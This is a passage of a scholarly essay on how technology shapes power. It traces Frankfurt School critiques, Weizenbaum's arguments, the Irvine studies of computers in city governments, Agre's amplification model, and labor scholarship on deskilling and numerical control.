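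The three kinds of mastery can clearly occur together, but the story gives no reason to think that one causes the next. A farmer who drains a marsh would still need property law or armed men to rule his neighbors, and societies with very little science had both. A more modest and defensible claim is that methods people develop for predicting things also work on people, which makes domination easier. For example, Wiener's gun predictor treated an enemy pilot as a source of statistics.

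Many readers have taken the book for an attack on reason as such. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, from the Frankfurt School's next generation, complained that such a sweeping critique left its authors no rational basis for their own criticism. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends them by citing their stated aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment" free of domination. However, they wrote far more about what was wrong with reason than about how to correct it.

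### Pollock's study of automation

Friedrich Pollock, an economist and Horkheimer's lifelong friend, wrote the Frankfurt School's most direct study of computers in industry, *Automation* (1956). Horkheimer and Adorno dedicated *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to him. The Charnel-House's *On the work of Friedrich Pollock* (2014) calls *Automation* "a workmanlike survey" of existing studies, and notes that he foresaw growing technological unemployment when most observers were optimistic.

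Pollock drew mainly on American material and listed 282 works in his bibliography. He covered developments up to the end of 1954 and treated 1955 in a separate part. His history of the electronic computer included Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. He defined automation as a production technique, joined to a method of gathering data, that aims to have machines, controlled by other machines, take over all the tasks people had performed, as far as costs allow. A power loom replaces muscle but still needs someone to watch it, and an automated line removes that need as well.

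Pollock's evidence had a large gap because American employers, fearing their workers' reaction, concealed how many jobs particular machines eliminated. He also acknowledged that mass unemployment had not yet arrived. Displaced workers were finding other jobs, some in the growing electronics industry. American unions wanted more protection, and asked for help from the company and the state for each displaced worker, gradual retirement for older employees, public works, and shorter hours at the same pay.

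Pollock forecast that a small group who understood and directed the automated system might come to direct a majority who depended on it. He had considered something similar in his earlier work on state capitalism, in which the government runs the economy in place of the market. As *Adorno on late capitalism* recounts, he thought that control might remain with a small political group, though planning could become more or less democratic in the long run. He also argued that automation might spare employees "soul-destroying drudgery", according to Wikipedia's *Friedrich Pollock*.

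Pollock's unemployment forecast was wrong for a long time. Unemployment was below 1 percent in West Germany by 1961 and about 3.5 percent in the United States in 1969. His forecast about control is harder to judge, since he gave no measure of how small the group would be or how dependent the majority. But he described a mechanism that researchers can look for, in which knowledge of the system becomes concentrated among a few people while others lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. Nearly seventy years later, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, centered on that loss of bargaining power.

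### Marcuse and the bias of technique

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Institute, later went further than Pollock and located domination in the machinery itself. In his 1941 essay *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, he still held that technics could promote either authoritarianism or liberty. His concern then was technological rationality, the habit of judging an action by how well it fits the apparatus that people have to use.

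His example was a man driving to a distant place. The driver picks his route from a highway map, on which towns, lakes and mountains are obstacles to get around. Signs direct him, advertisements suggest what he should enjoy, and a parking area marks the best view. All of this helps him, and ignoring it would only make his trip harder. Nobody forces him to obey, because in his situation obeying and acting sensibly have become the same thing.

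In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse gave up the idea that technology is neutral. He now argued that domination operates "already in the concept and construction of techniques". He thought modern science was suited in advance to controlling people because it describes nature as matter to predict and manipulate, whatever the purpose. The productivity of this technology also provides enough comfort to remove most people's reasons for objecting.

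This was partly a disagreement with other Marxists. In the classical theory, as Marcuse summarized it, workers destroy capitalism's political apparatus but keep its technological apparatus and run it for everyone. But if domination is built into the technique, workers who take over a factory also inherit its discipline. Soviet history gives this some support. In 1918 Lenin urged Soviet industry to try the Taylor system, the American method of timing and prescribing workers' movements.

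But Marcuse also called automation "the great catalyst of advanced industrial society", and he quoted Karl Marx's prediction that labor time would one day cease to be the measure of wealth. If machines did nearly all the necessary work, employers could no longer organize people's lives around it. He even suggested that scientists in a free society would form different concepts of nature and establish "essentially different facts", though he never gave an example of one.

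### Habermas's objection

Habermas replied in 1968 with *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. It rests on a distinction between work and interaction. Work follows technical rules, which depend on what is true about the world, and someone who breaks them fails, as when a bridge collapses. Interaction follows norms, which depend on people understanding and accepting them. Other people penalize someone who breaks a promise, even though that person has made no technical mistake.

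Habermas then asked what a different technology could be. Following the sociologist Arnold Gehlen, he described the history of tools as the gradual replacement of human functions, first those of the hands and legs, then the body's energy, then the senses, and finally the brain. On this account, technology develops from the structure of work, which every society must do to survive, so it is a project of the whole species, and a free society would still use the same physics to design its bridges. Marcuse wanted people to treat nature as a partner instead of an object, but a partner has to be able to answer, which nature cannot do. Habermas concluded that no alternative science was available and that Marcuse's hopes were really about relations between people.

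He agreed that there was a danger, but saw it in governments increasingly treating questions about norms as technical problems. Whether to demolish a neighborhood for a highway then looks like a traffic calculation, and the residents seem to have nothing to contribute because they are not engineers. His remedy was public discussion in which nobody can impose an answer by force.

Habermas had the stronger argument about science, since nobody has produced a rival physics. His distinction between technical rules and norms works less well for machines. The police app in Xinjiang runs on ordinary programming, but someone decided that avoiding the front door should count as suspicious. The app turns this norm about how people should behave into a technical rule.

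### Feenberg and the Minitel

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher and former student of Marcuse, accepted in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) and later books that nobody needs a different physics, but he denied that machines are neutral. Several designs for a device will usually work, so efficiency alone does not determine which one is chosen. Customers, employers and laws also influence the choice. Later engineers learn the chosen design as a standard and regard it as purely technical.

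Steamboat boilers are one of his examples. Explosions on American steamboats killed or injured more than five thousand people before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Builders could have made safer boilers earlier, but owners did not want to pay for them. Once the rules were in force, thicker walls and safety valves became part of what engineers meant by a proper boiler. These features reflected a political decision, but they were still technical parts of the design.

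Users can also reopen such decisions. Feenberg's main example is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone administration began giving to households in the early 1980s. Officials planned it as a source of information, beginning with an electronic telephone directory. During a trial in Strasbourg, users began using one service's technical message facility to write to one another. Other companies copied the idea, and anonymous chat, much of it sexual, became one of the network's most popular and profitable uses. The Minitel's purpose shifted from distributing information to connecting people, with little change to the equipment.

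The Minitel is good evidence against Marcuse's more pessimistic passages, because ordinary people changed a large state system without a revolution or a new science. It is weaker evidence that users can take power from the people who run such a system. The administration still owned the network, and it had good reason to tolerate what users had done because it shared the charges for each minute of chat with the companies that ran the services. A person in Xinjiang has no comparable opportunity, since the police control the app and gain nothing from letting their targets experiment with it.

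### Could anything count against the theory?

Horkheimer and Adorno wrote of the entertainment industry that "anyone who resists can survive only by being incorporated". By that rule, a protest song confirms the industry's power whether it fails or succeeds. Horkheimer treated private doubt the same way, writing that "well-informed cynicism is only another mode of conformity." In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse wrote that he would waver between two contradictory hypotheses: that advanced industrial society could contain any fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces existed which might break it open. Together, these hypotheses could account for both the student revolts of 1968 and their failure.

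Critical theorists had a reason for not proposing tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horkheimer held in the 1930s that critical theory develops an insight that people first gain by living in a society, and does not sort facts under general laws. That may describe how someone comes to see an injustice, but it does not help a skeptic decide whether the theorist is right.

Some of the tradition's claims could turn out to be wrong. Horkheimer compared subjective reason to a razor blade sharpened so often that it becomes too thin even for the formal tasks left to it. He meant human thinking, so the success of computers at formal tasks doesn't strictly refute him, but it suggests that purely instrumental calculation can keep improving. Pollock's forecasts could also be tested, and one of them failed for decades. Feenberg's claim would be hard to defend if historians kept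 finding that only one workable design had ever existed.

The problem has returned in recent criticism of AI. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) object that critics in the humanities often judge the whole technology by one foolish or offensive answer to a prompt. Language models produce their answers by probability, so the same prompt may give a different result the next time. Many critics also focused on image generators that drew hands with extra fingers, and their critiques were nearly invalidated when newer models fixed the fault.

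Offert and Dhaliwal want more criticism, and they accept that the social harms other scholars have described are structural and widespread. They object to how critics infer structural harm from one bad output. They ask for "a probabilistic form of critique" and warn against merely copying engineers' benchmarks. A critic arguing in Horkheimer's manner that a chatbot encourages people to think only about means would have to collect many conversations under stated conditions, and say beforehand what result would show the opposite.

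### Who holds the power

In their books of the 1940s, Horkheimer and Adorno still attributed domination to particular groups. Horkheimer wrote of economic groups that might install a dictatorship, and he and Adorno described a society splitting into "rackets", powerful cliques that offer protection in return for loyalty. In Marcuse's work of 1964, such groups were harder to identify. He thought that owners and bosses were turning into bureaucrats in a corporate machine, and that the source of exploitation "disappears behind the façade of objective rationality". This kind of danger hardly fits an account centred on power, because it is close to that of the railway timetables of 1914, which constrained everyone although nobody was in control.

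In the early 1940s, members of the Institute disagreed about who held power in Nazi Germany. Pollock thought the state had taken command of the economy and that political officials now mattered more than owners. According to Wikipedia, Horkheimer and Adorno broadly agreed with him, while Marcuse sided with the political scientist Franz Neumann, who wrote *Behemoth* (1942) partly to refute Pollock. Neumann held that large private firms were still the basis of the system.

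Pollock could point to the regime's control of prices and allocation of raw materials, and Neumann to the big companies, most of which stayed in private hands and made good profits. The idea of technological rationality could not settle the dispute, because officials and managers both calculated efficiently. The answer mattered a great deal to what the regime's opponents should do, because taking the big companies from their owners would have removed the regime's foundation if Neumann was right, but put more of the economy under officials' control if Pollock was.

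## Critics in the 1970s who said computers strengthen existing rulers

Friedrich Pollock and Franz Neumann disagreed about whether officials or company owners held power in Nazi Germany, and neither had a way to measure it. In the 1970s a group at the University of California, Irvine, took up a similar but smaller question. They went to American city halls to find out which officials gain influence when a government installs computers. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a broader claim without a survey. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers had preserved America's institutions, and with them the power of the people in charge. Abbe Mowshowitz's *The Conquest of Will*, another critical book about computing, came out the same year.

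### Computers that arrived just in time

Weizenbaum, whose family had fled Nazi Germany when he was 13, had helped build one of the systems he used as an example. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work, recounts that he joined General Electric in 1955 to work on a system that processed checks for the Bank of America. The number of checks Americans wrote each year had risen from four billion in 1943 to eight billion in 1952, and bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. Clerks had been handling the checks by hand, and the new machine instead read characters in magnetic ink along the bottom of each one.

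In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), Weizenbaum called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force" when asked whether computers were reinforcing old power structures. Without it, he said, the banks might have had to make a social invention, such as decentralizing or reorganizing by region. He said the computer came "just in time" to make social inventions unnecessary, so power stayed where it was or became more solid.

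Weizenbaum applied this reasoning to the whole country in his book. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, he wrote that "there has been no computer revolution" if a revolution is measured by how deeply it changes society. He argued that computers had helped "to entrench and stabilize social and political structures" that Americans might otherwise have rebuilt or allowed to fail.

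Nobody has to intend this result. An institution under strain can change its structure or buy a machine that lets it continue as before, and the people who run it will usually prefer the machine. Weizenbaum had not thought about politics while he worked on the check system. He remembered "a whale of a lot of fun" and hard technical problems, such as getting crumpled checks through a machine.

Longreads' *a certain danger lurks there* (2023) describes Weizenbaum's computer revolution as a counter-revolution that strengthened repressive power structures. The argument depends on what would have happened without computers, and banks are weak evidence for that. They might have hired more clerks or charged more for each check. Even if they had reorganized by region, they could have kept the same owners. Check processing supports only the smaller claim that a machine can spare an institution the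 trouble of reorganizing.

Schools are a better example for Weizenbaum's argument, because there he could name the question that computers help people avoid. Someone who asks why a child can't read may find that the child comes to school hungry, that the classes are too large, or that the teachers lack qualifications. Those problems are expensive and embarrassing. Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that people find it much more comfortable to flood the schools with computers and say they are helping. Even if reading scores then rose, he thought, someone should still ask why the children had been unable to read.

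Weizenbaum also rejected the defense that a computer is a mere tool, which its buyers may use for good or evil. A helicopter can rescue people or serve as a gunship, and in an abstract, ideal society nobody could predict which it would do. In the actual United States, Weizenbaum thought, anyone could predict that the military would adopt a new computer technology, since military money had paid for most computer research. He based this prediction on the society that bought the machines, so different buyers would have changed it.

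Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, asked whether anybody except governments and very large corporations could use giant computer systems and networks, and whether such organizations would use them "mainly for antihuman purposes". Computers were expensive enough to make this a reasonable worry, but their price was about to fall. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("badly aged"), objects that Weizenbaum overlooked a movement of activists around San Francisco who shared some of his fears. They attacked IBM's large machines as instruments of control and wanted small, cheap computers as a counterforce. Sarasin thinks Weizenbaum's book was already out of date when the Apple II went on sale in 1977.

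Weizenbaum was wrong if he expected only governments and corporations to use networks, since billions of people now use them. But a person can own a computer and still have no say in how a bank or a government uses its own. Sarasin's other criticism is stronger. He says Weizenbaum claimed that computers strengthen ruling elites without any sociological analysis of how they do so, and often wrote "the computer" when he meant his own specialty, artificial intelligence.

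### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's second argument was that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers can do them. It rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a form of calculation that people can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which also includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

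A program that recommends bail, for example, might add points for each earlier arrest and compare the total with a threshold. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program decides, whereas a judge chooses when asking whether it would be right to jail a particular defendant who missed a hearing to look after a sick child. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might get some right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Because he objected to those bases, a more accurate program would not have changed his mind.

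Weizenbaum had seen from his own program how willingly people might hand such tasks over. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and built a reply from the highest-ranking one. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" often have someone definite in mind, so the program could ask who they meant. Although ELIZA understood nothing, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone.

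Weizenbaum gave both a temporary and a permanent version of the rule against such uses. The temporary version is that people "do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so they should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom. A wise computer would remove that objection. But Weizenbaum also wrote that a computer's grounds for a judgment would be unacceptable "always and necessarily". He reasoned that people learn about the world by growing up as human beings, which a computer cannot do, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. Human judges, though, regularly sentence people whose lives are alien to them. The gap between a person and a machine is surely wider, but Weizenbaum did not say how wide a gap must be to disqualify a judge.

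He connected this argument with power through responsibility. In the 1972 article he wrote that governments and armies relied on huge programs that nobody fully understood, and that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's answers. His father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but the son could at least read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. People subject to a computer's answer have nobody to argue with, which suits officials who would rather not explain their decisions. A legislature can partly fix this by holding officials responsible for the results of the programs they rely on.

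### The quarrel with John McCarthy

John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum (1976) answered it point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy had traced the book to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the political charge to the older habit of calling people "pinko" and called the claim about MIT "bizarre and absurd".

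McCarthy and Weizenbaum argued about which tasks computers should do. McCarthy observed that computers should not do a task that nobody should do, and Weizenbaum agreed. But McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, much as some surgeons come to regard the people they cut open.

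Researchers could check this prediction by asking patients, but Weizenbaum offered it only as a belief. One recent anecdote suggests otherwise. After OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, the company's head of safety wrote that talking to it about stress had left her feeling "heard & warm", and she wondered whether this was what therapy was like. Weizenbaum would probably have seen her reaction as a sign of the very problem he feared. If so, it is hard to see what a patient could report that would count against his prediction.

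Their dispute over speech recognition came closer to the question of power. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the Defense Department funded this research in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum replied that he had written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, and that in his own opinion governments and other large organizations would also use the results for snooping. He cited a *New York Times* report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the country and sorting them by computer. The agency left out telephone calls, he argued, only because computers could not yet recognize speech. This argument is better than the one about banks because Weizenbaum could point to an organization that was already doing something similar and to the one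 technical obstacle that kept it from doing more.

McCarthy's list of the book's five main points, as Weizenbaum reproduced it, included the claims that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans and that certain people and institutions are bad, but not the claim that computers had saved institutions from having to change. Weizenbaum did not complain about the omission. He said that if the book had one main point, it was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from science, religion, politics or computing. He also accused McCarthy of being preoccupied with power. In 1976 Weizenbaum placed more weight on the danger of seeing everything, including people, in terms of computers than on the danger of power, though later readers remember him as a critic of power. In this emphasis he resembled Max Horkheimer, from whom he took the term "instrumental reason".

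The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made different objections in *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a review he sent to *The New York Times* that March. He thought Weizenbaum exaggerated how much inventions change societies, for example by attributing Black Americans' move to the cities to the mechanical cotton picker. Weizenbaum feared that people who came to see human beings as machines would feel free to treat them as machines. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies in history, including the Nazis, had believed firmly in a special life force and thought their own people had more of it.

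Lederberg was less comfortable about inventions that add to the power of irrational people, but he doubted that anyone could identify the dangerous ones beforehand. Machines that understood speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Lederberg later revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments. In an email to a colleague that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his own review.

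The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem agreed with Weizenbaum that there was a political danger, but argued in a 1980 review, quoted by Sarasin, that it lay in the world's power structures and not in the technology. He thought moral appeals to scientists therefore distracted readers from what mattered. Weizenbaum did rely on such appeals. He wrote that scientists must learn to say "No!" and dismissed the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" because it would permit any crime. This is a good reply to the excuse, but it does not show that a scientist's refusal changes who holds power. Norbert Wiener had conceded that limit about his own refusal in 1946.

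### Five guesses about city hall

Kenneth Kraemer and William Dutton, two political scientists in the Irvine group, looked for the evidence that Weizenbaum's argument lacked. For their first large study, *Technology and Urban Management* (Dutton and Kraemer, 1977), they surveyed the chief executives of the larger American cities and counties. They found that top managers tended to gain control over junior staff, clients and elected officials where computers supplied those managers with information. But much of the evidence came from the executives' own opinions of what computers had done for them.

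The next study, *The interests served by technological reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979), used data collected in 1976 in 42 cities with more than 50,000 people. All 42 already had computers, and the researchers chose cities that differed in how advanced the equipment was and how the city organized it. Six investigators spent an average of three person-weeks on each city, interviewing officials and reading records. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not changed the influence of each kind of official. When the investigators (normally two per city) disagreed, they went back to the case histories.

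The study compared five hypotheses about who would gain from a city's computers. The bureaucratic hypothesis is that professional managers benefit, because they can use data such as weekly reports of each department's spending to check on their subordinates and support their recommendations. The technocratic hypothesis is that planners and analysts benefit, because only they understand how the system works and what it can do. The old-style hypothesis is that the elected mayor and council benefit, because they have formal control of the city and can use its data to cut costs, watch the bureaucracy or send out campaign mail. The pluralist hypothesis is that all three groups benefit, because they all influence what the city does with its computers.

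The fifth hypothesis, reinforcement politics, is that whoever already controls the city will also control the computer and use it in ways that add to that control. A computer should therefore help the manager in one city and the mayor in another. Unlike the other hypotheses, which start from a computer's effects on an organization, this one starts from how the organization uses the computer.

Some scholars at the time argued that computers had no effect on power because officials could easily ignore a crude printout. Kraemer and Dutton found that officials often did ignore them. They distinguished data banks, which pool facts about a city's people and economy, from operational systems, which record the government's own spending, staff and workload. Any given kind of official used data banks as a general practice in only about one city in ten. Operational systems were more popular, and managers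 in about half the cities routinely used them to monitor departments, make decisions and document their positions.

Even so, the investigators judged that computing had changed at least one official's influence in about 80 percent of the cities. It had raised some officials' influence in 54 percent and lowered some officials' influence in 27 percent. Managers and planners each gained influence in about 27 percent of the cities, mayors in 19 percent and department heads in 18 percent. Only the councils lost influence more often than they gained it. They lost it in 20 percent of the cities and gained it in 5 percent, or about two of the 42.

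These figures fit awkwardly with Kraemer and Dutton's definition of a power shift, taken from the political economist Anthony Downs, in which one person becomes more effective in making decisions at another's expense. If the three overall percentages count cities in the same way, 54 and 27 add up to almost exactly the percentage of cities with any change, so hardly any city had both a winner and a loser. Perhaps the losers were people the investigators did not rate, such as junior staff or residents. Officials may also have been happier to talk about influence they had gained than influence they had lost.

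### Why they chose reinforcement

At first the results seemed to favor the pluralist hypothesis. No group dominated, every group gained somewhere, and in cities where one kind of official used computers heavily, the others usually did too. But averages over many cities can hide what happened within each one. If the computer helped only the manager in one city, only the planners in a second and only the mayor in a third, each group would gain in a third of the cities, and power would appear to be shared even though only one group gained in each city.

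Kraemer and Dutton therefore checked whether different officials tended to gain in the same cities. If pluralism were right, the mayor and the planners should also tend to gain in cities where the manager gained. They found that one official's gains were largely independent of another's, which suggested that different cities had different winners.

They then compared the winners with each city's form of government. Computing tended to raise the mayor's influence in strong-mayor cities, where an elected mayor runs the departments, and the manager's in council-manager cities, where the council hires a professional to run them. In the larger cities, influence moved away from the top manager and toward planners and departments, which already had more independence there than in smaller places. Reinforcement politics predicts each of these results. These results also narrow the finding of the 1977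 survey, because computers seem to have helped managers mainly where managers were already strong.

In a council-manager city, the council has the most formal power because it can dismiss the manager, yet councils lost influence more often than any other group. This result supports the reinforcement hypothesis only if day-to-day influence matters more than formal authority. Kraemer and Dutton also explained the planners' gains partly by the growing importance of federal grants and reporting requirements, which had given planners a larger role. But having a growing role is not quite the same as already being in control. If researchers decide who was in control after seeing who gained influence, no result could count against the hypothesis.

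The investigators also knew how each city was governed when they scored it, and someone who knows that the mayor runs a city may be quicker to notice that the mayor benefits from its computer. They visited at one point in time, so they had to reconstruct years of change from interviews and documents. Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged this limit and pointed out that all their cities had at least a moderate level of automation.

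The most important limit of these studies, for any argument about rulers and ruled, is that they examined power among officials. A computer could make the mayor and the manager much more powerful relative to residents without changing the balance of power between the two officials. Kraemer and Dutton noted, for example, that using a computer to send out utility bills has no obvious effect on relations among officials, but a subtle and troubling one on relations between a government and its public.

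Studies outside the 42 cities supported the idea of reinforcement politics. Alan Westin concluded from case studies of American federal, state and local agencies, published in 1972, that computers had consolidated governmental power more than they had redistributed it. Erik Hoffman concluded in a 1977 study of the Soviet Union that information technology gave Communist Party leaders new means to pursue their old goals. Governments with very different politics thus similarly used computers to strengthen existing power.

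### From officials to citizens

Rob Kling, a computer scientist at Irvine, extended the question to citizens. In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) examined how more than 700 city and county governments used their computers. If governments followed what the paper calls managerial rationalism, they would use computers for services that reach citizens directly and give them more choices. If they followed reinforcement politics, they would favor using computers for routine administration, basic services, and control over their own departments and over people who depend on welfare and other social services.

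Governments mostly used computers for finance, police, fire services, highways and sanitation, and much less for social services. They sought efficiency more than equity. They also used computers to enforce laws and regulations, such as local codes. Kling and Kraemer concluded that reinforcement politics described these choices better.

A government that cared only about saving money would probably also have automated finance offices and police departments first, because they handle so many routine records. Kling and Kraemer also described basic services, efficiency and law enforcement as the historically dominant interests of citizens, and to that extent the computers gave most voters what they wanted. People on welfare might still suffer, but they would suffer because of what a majority wanted, and not only because of a narrow circle of rulers.

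### Agre's amplification model

James Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer brought the city research together in 1982 and called computing a "conservative technology". They proposed letting the public take part in local governments' decisions about computers. Philip Agre, who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, built on their work in *Real-Time Politics* (2002) to explain the political effects of the internet. He thought the reinforcement model was too coarse because it addresses whether a new technology has changed some large feature of a political system, such as who controls it. The model predicts that the technology has not changed that feature.

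Agre used "force" to mean the combined effect of many people doing what an institution has organized them to do, as when thousands of party workers all try to win the next election. In his amplification model, the internet changes nothing by itself, but it lets people do more of what they were already trying to do. The forces within an institution push against each other, so strengthening them may leave the institution as it was or break the compromise that held it together. His model allows the second result, which the reinforcement model rules out.

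One of his examples was American elections. Cheaper opinion research helps each party find the voters in the middle, so both compete for the same few people and elections become closer. But the same research also helps a party that controls redistricting draw safe districts, where elections are hardly competitive. A researcher who asked only whether better polling makes elections closer would get a different answer depending on where they looked.

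Computers can also amplify forces that don't belong to people in power. Lee Felsenstein, a Berkeley activist and engineer with some claim to have invented the personal computer, wanted to help volunteers who kept political bulletin boards. They took telephone calls about coming events and wrote the details on slips of paper, and many burned out. A large computer would have cost far too much, so Felsenstein worked on small ones. Sarasin accuses Weizenbaum of missing this side of computing. Other people soon used Felsenstein's technology for their own purposes, as his model would suggest they might.

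Agre's model is so flexible that it can explain opposite outcomes. Whether a government becomes more or less centralized, the model implies that a force pushing in that direction must have grown. Agre admitted that nobody has enough information to add up all the internet's effects. His model is most useful as advice about where to look, and researchers can test it only if they name the forces and predict which will win before they see the outcome.

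Both models apply to the use of AI by Chinese police. The local bureaus that announced they were using DeepSeek's language models already had great power over residents, and reinforcement politics predicts that the new tool will add to it. A researcher following Agre would also look for conflict inside the police, for instance between the junior officers whom the Xinjiang app scored and their superiors. But an announcement does not show who gained power. To find out, researchers would have to ask whose decisions changed, as the Irvine investigators did, and they would have to ask residents too.

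## Labor scholarship on machines that move skill from workers to managers

The Irvine investigators rated the influence of mayors, managers and planners, but not of the clerks who typed in the data. Labor scholars began with people like those clerks and asked what a machine does to the skill, pay and bargaining power of the person who works with it.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) set off this research. Braverman had to leave Brooklyn College within a year because of the Depression, and in 1937 he began an apprenticeship as a coppersmith at the Brooklyn navy yard. He later worked in Ohio's steel industry, where one company fired him at the FBI's instigation, and then became a publisher. He noticed a contradiction in the literature on occupations. Experts wrote that automation demanded ever more education and intelligence, but they also wrote, sometimes the same experts,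 that jobs had become too petty to hold anyone's interest. Braverman argued that the second description fitted most workers' jobs, and that employers had good reasons to make jobs that way.

### How planning leaves the shop floor

Braverman started from Karl Marx's point that an employer buys a worker's capacity to work rather than a fixed amount of work. When a company hires a machinist for a day, the number of parts it gets depends on how the work goes. A machinist who knows more about the job than the boss does can largely decide how long it should take. Controlling the work is therefore a practical problem for the employer, and Braverman saw management as the attempt to solve it.

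Braverman divided the method of the American engineer Frederick Taylor into three steps. Managers first study how workers do a job and write down what they learn, so that the knowledge no longer exists only in the workers' heads. A planning office then uses this knowledge to decide how each job should be done. Finally, every worker gets written instructions that specify the task, the method and the time allowed. A machinist who used to look at a drawing and choose the cutting tool, the speed and the order of the cuts now follows a card that specifies them.

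Braverman described the transfer of knowledge from the people who cut metal to those who plan the cutting as the separation of conception from execution. The Next Layer's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* quotes his account of a "paper replica of production" that develops in the office and creates new occupations there, some of which require considerable skill.

### Babbage's wage principle

Once managers have the plan, they can divide the remaining work among people who earn different wages. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that dividing the work makes pin makers faster, because each of them practices one task and loses no time changing to another. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, argued in 1832 that dividing the work saves on wages, because an owner who gives the whole job to one person must hire someone skilled enough for the hardest part and pay that person's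 wage for the easy parts too.

Suppose that a job takes 10 hours. Two of them need a skilled worker, who earns $30 an hour, and the other eight are plain work that someone will do for $12. If the skilled worker does everything, the job costs

10 × $30 = $300

If the company divides it, the job costs

(2 × $30) + (8 × $12) = $60 + $96 = $156

The $144 saving is the eight plain hours multiplied by the $18 difference in wages, and it doesn't require anyone to work faster. Babbage's own figures for English pins were more extreme. He calculated that pins would cost about three and three-quarter times as much if one worker with all the necessary skills made them from start to finish.

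The skilled worker now spends two hours on each job instead of ten, so the company needs five times as many jobs to keep that person busy. The people who do the plain work are easy to replace, so it is hard for them to ask for more than $12. But dividing a job also adds costs. Three extra hours of planning at $40 an hour would shrink the saving to $24, and a fourth would make the undivided job cheaper.

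Babbage applied the same principle to mental work. He described how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had produced a huge set of mathematical tables in the 1790s. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group turned them into numerical instructions, and 60 to 80 people did little but add and subtract. Babbage wanted a machine to take over this arithmetic. Splitting a job into simple steps makes it cheaper to do and easier to automate.

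In all these cases, an employer who cares only about cost behaves exactly like one who wants power over the workers. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher needs a case where the arrangement that gives managers more control is not the cheaper one. David Noble, a historian at MIT, believed he had found such a case.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Noble studied machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts for other machines. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate these tools.

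General Electric and a few smaller companies worked on record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape made the machine repeat the movements and produce a copy. The tape captured what the machinist knew, including small adjustments he or she might never have been able to put into words. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked at General Electric in those years, built his novel *Player Piano* (1952) around the idea.

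Numerical control doesn't require a machinist to make the first part. A planner uses the engineer's drawing to select the tools and speeds. A programmer translates the plan into coordinate instructions, such as moving the cutter four inches along one axis and two and a half along another. The programmer has to break a curve into many short moves, which takes so much arithmetic that complicated parts required a computer. An electronic control reads the instructions from punched tape or cards and drives the motors. In the early machines, it also used feedback to correct the cutter's position, much as Norbert Wiener's mechanism had corrected the aim of a gun.

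The United States Air Force paid for most of the development of numerical control. In 1949 it gave a contract to John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. Parsons brought in MIT, which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control over ten years, including money for more than a hundred machines for its contractors' factories and payments to the contractors for learning to use them. As James Fallows pointed out in The New York Review of Books, the early machines were so expensive that companies would use them only when the Air Force subsidized them.

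In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that numerical control was chosen over record-playback for political reasons. Only a machinist could make the recording for record-playback, so machinists stayed in charge and set the speed of the work. With numerical control, the program came from an office. That appealed to managers at General Electric, whose workers had gone on a long strike in 1946. It also appealed to Air Force officers, who wanted uniform parts from many contractors, and to engineers who preferred a mathematical description of a part to a copy of a machinist's hand movements. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, summarizes his claim as being that military money decided the matter "despite the absence of clear economic advantages".

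This argument is hard to test because record-playback never received comparable support, so nobody knows how good or cheap it would have become. It also could only replay a machinist's movements, so no amount of money would have let it cut shapes that the machinist could not, and the Air Force wanted such shapes for fast aircraft. Critics found other faults. According to the obituary, the labor historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, complained in *Science* of a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the book, thought Noble had neglected economic explanations of innovation.

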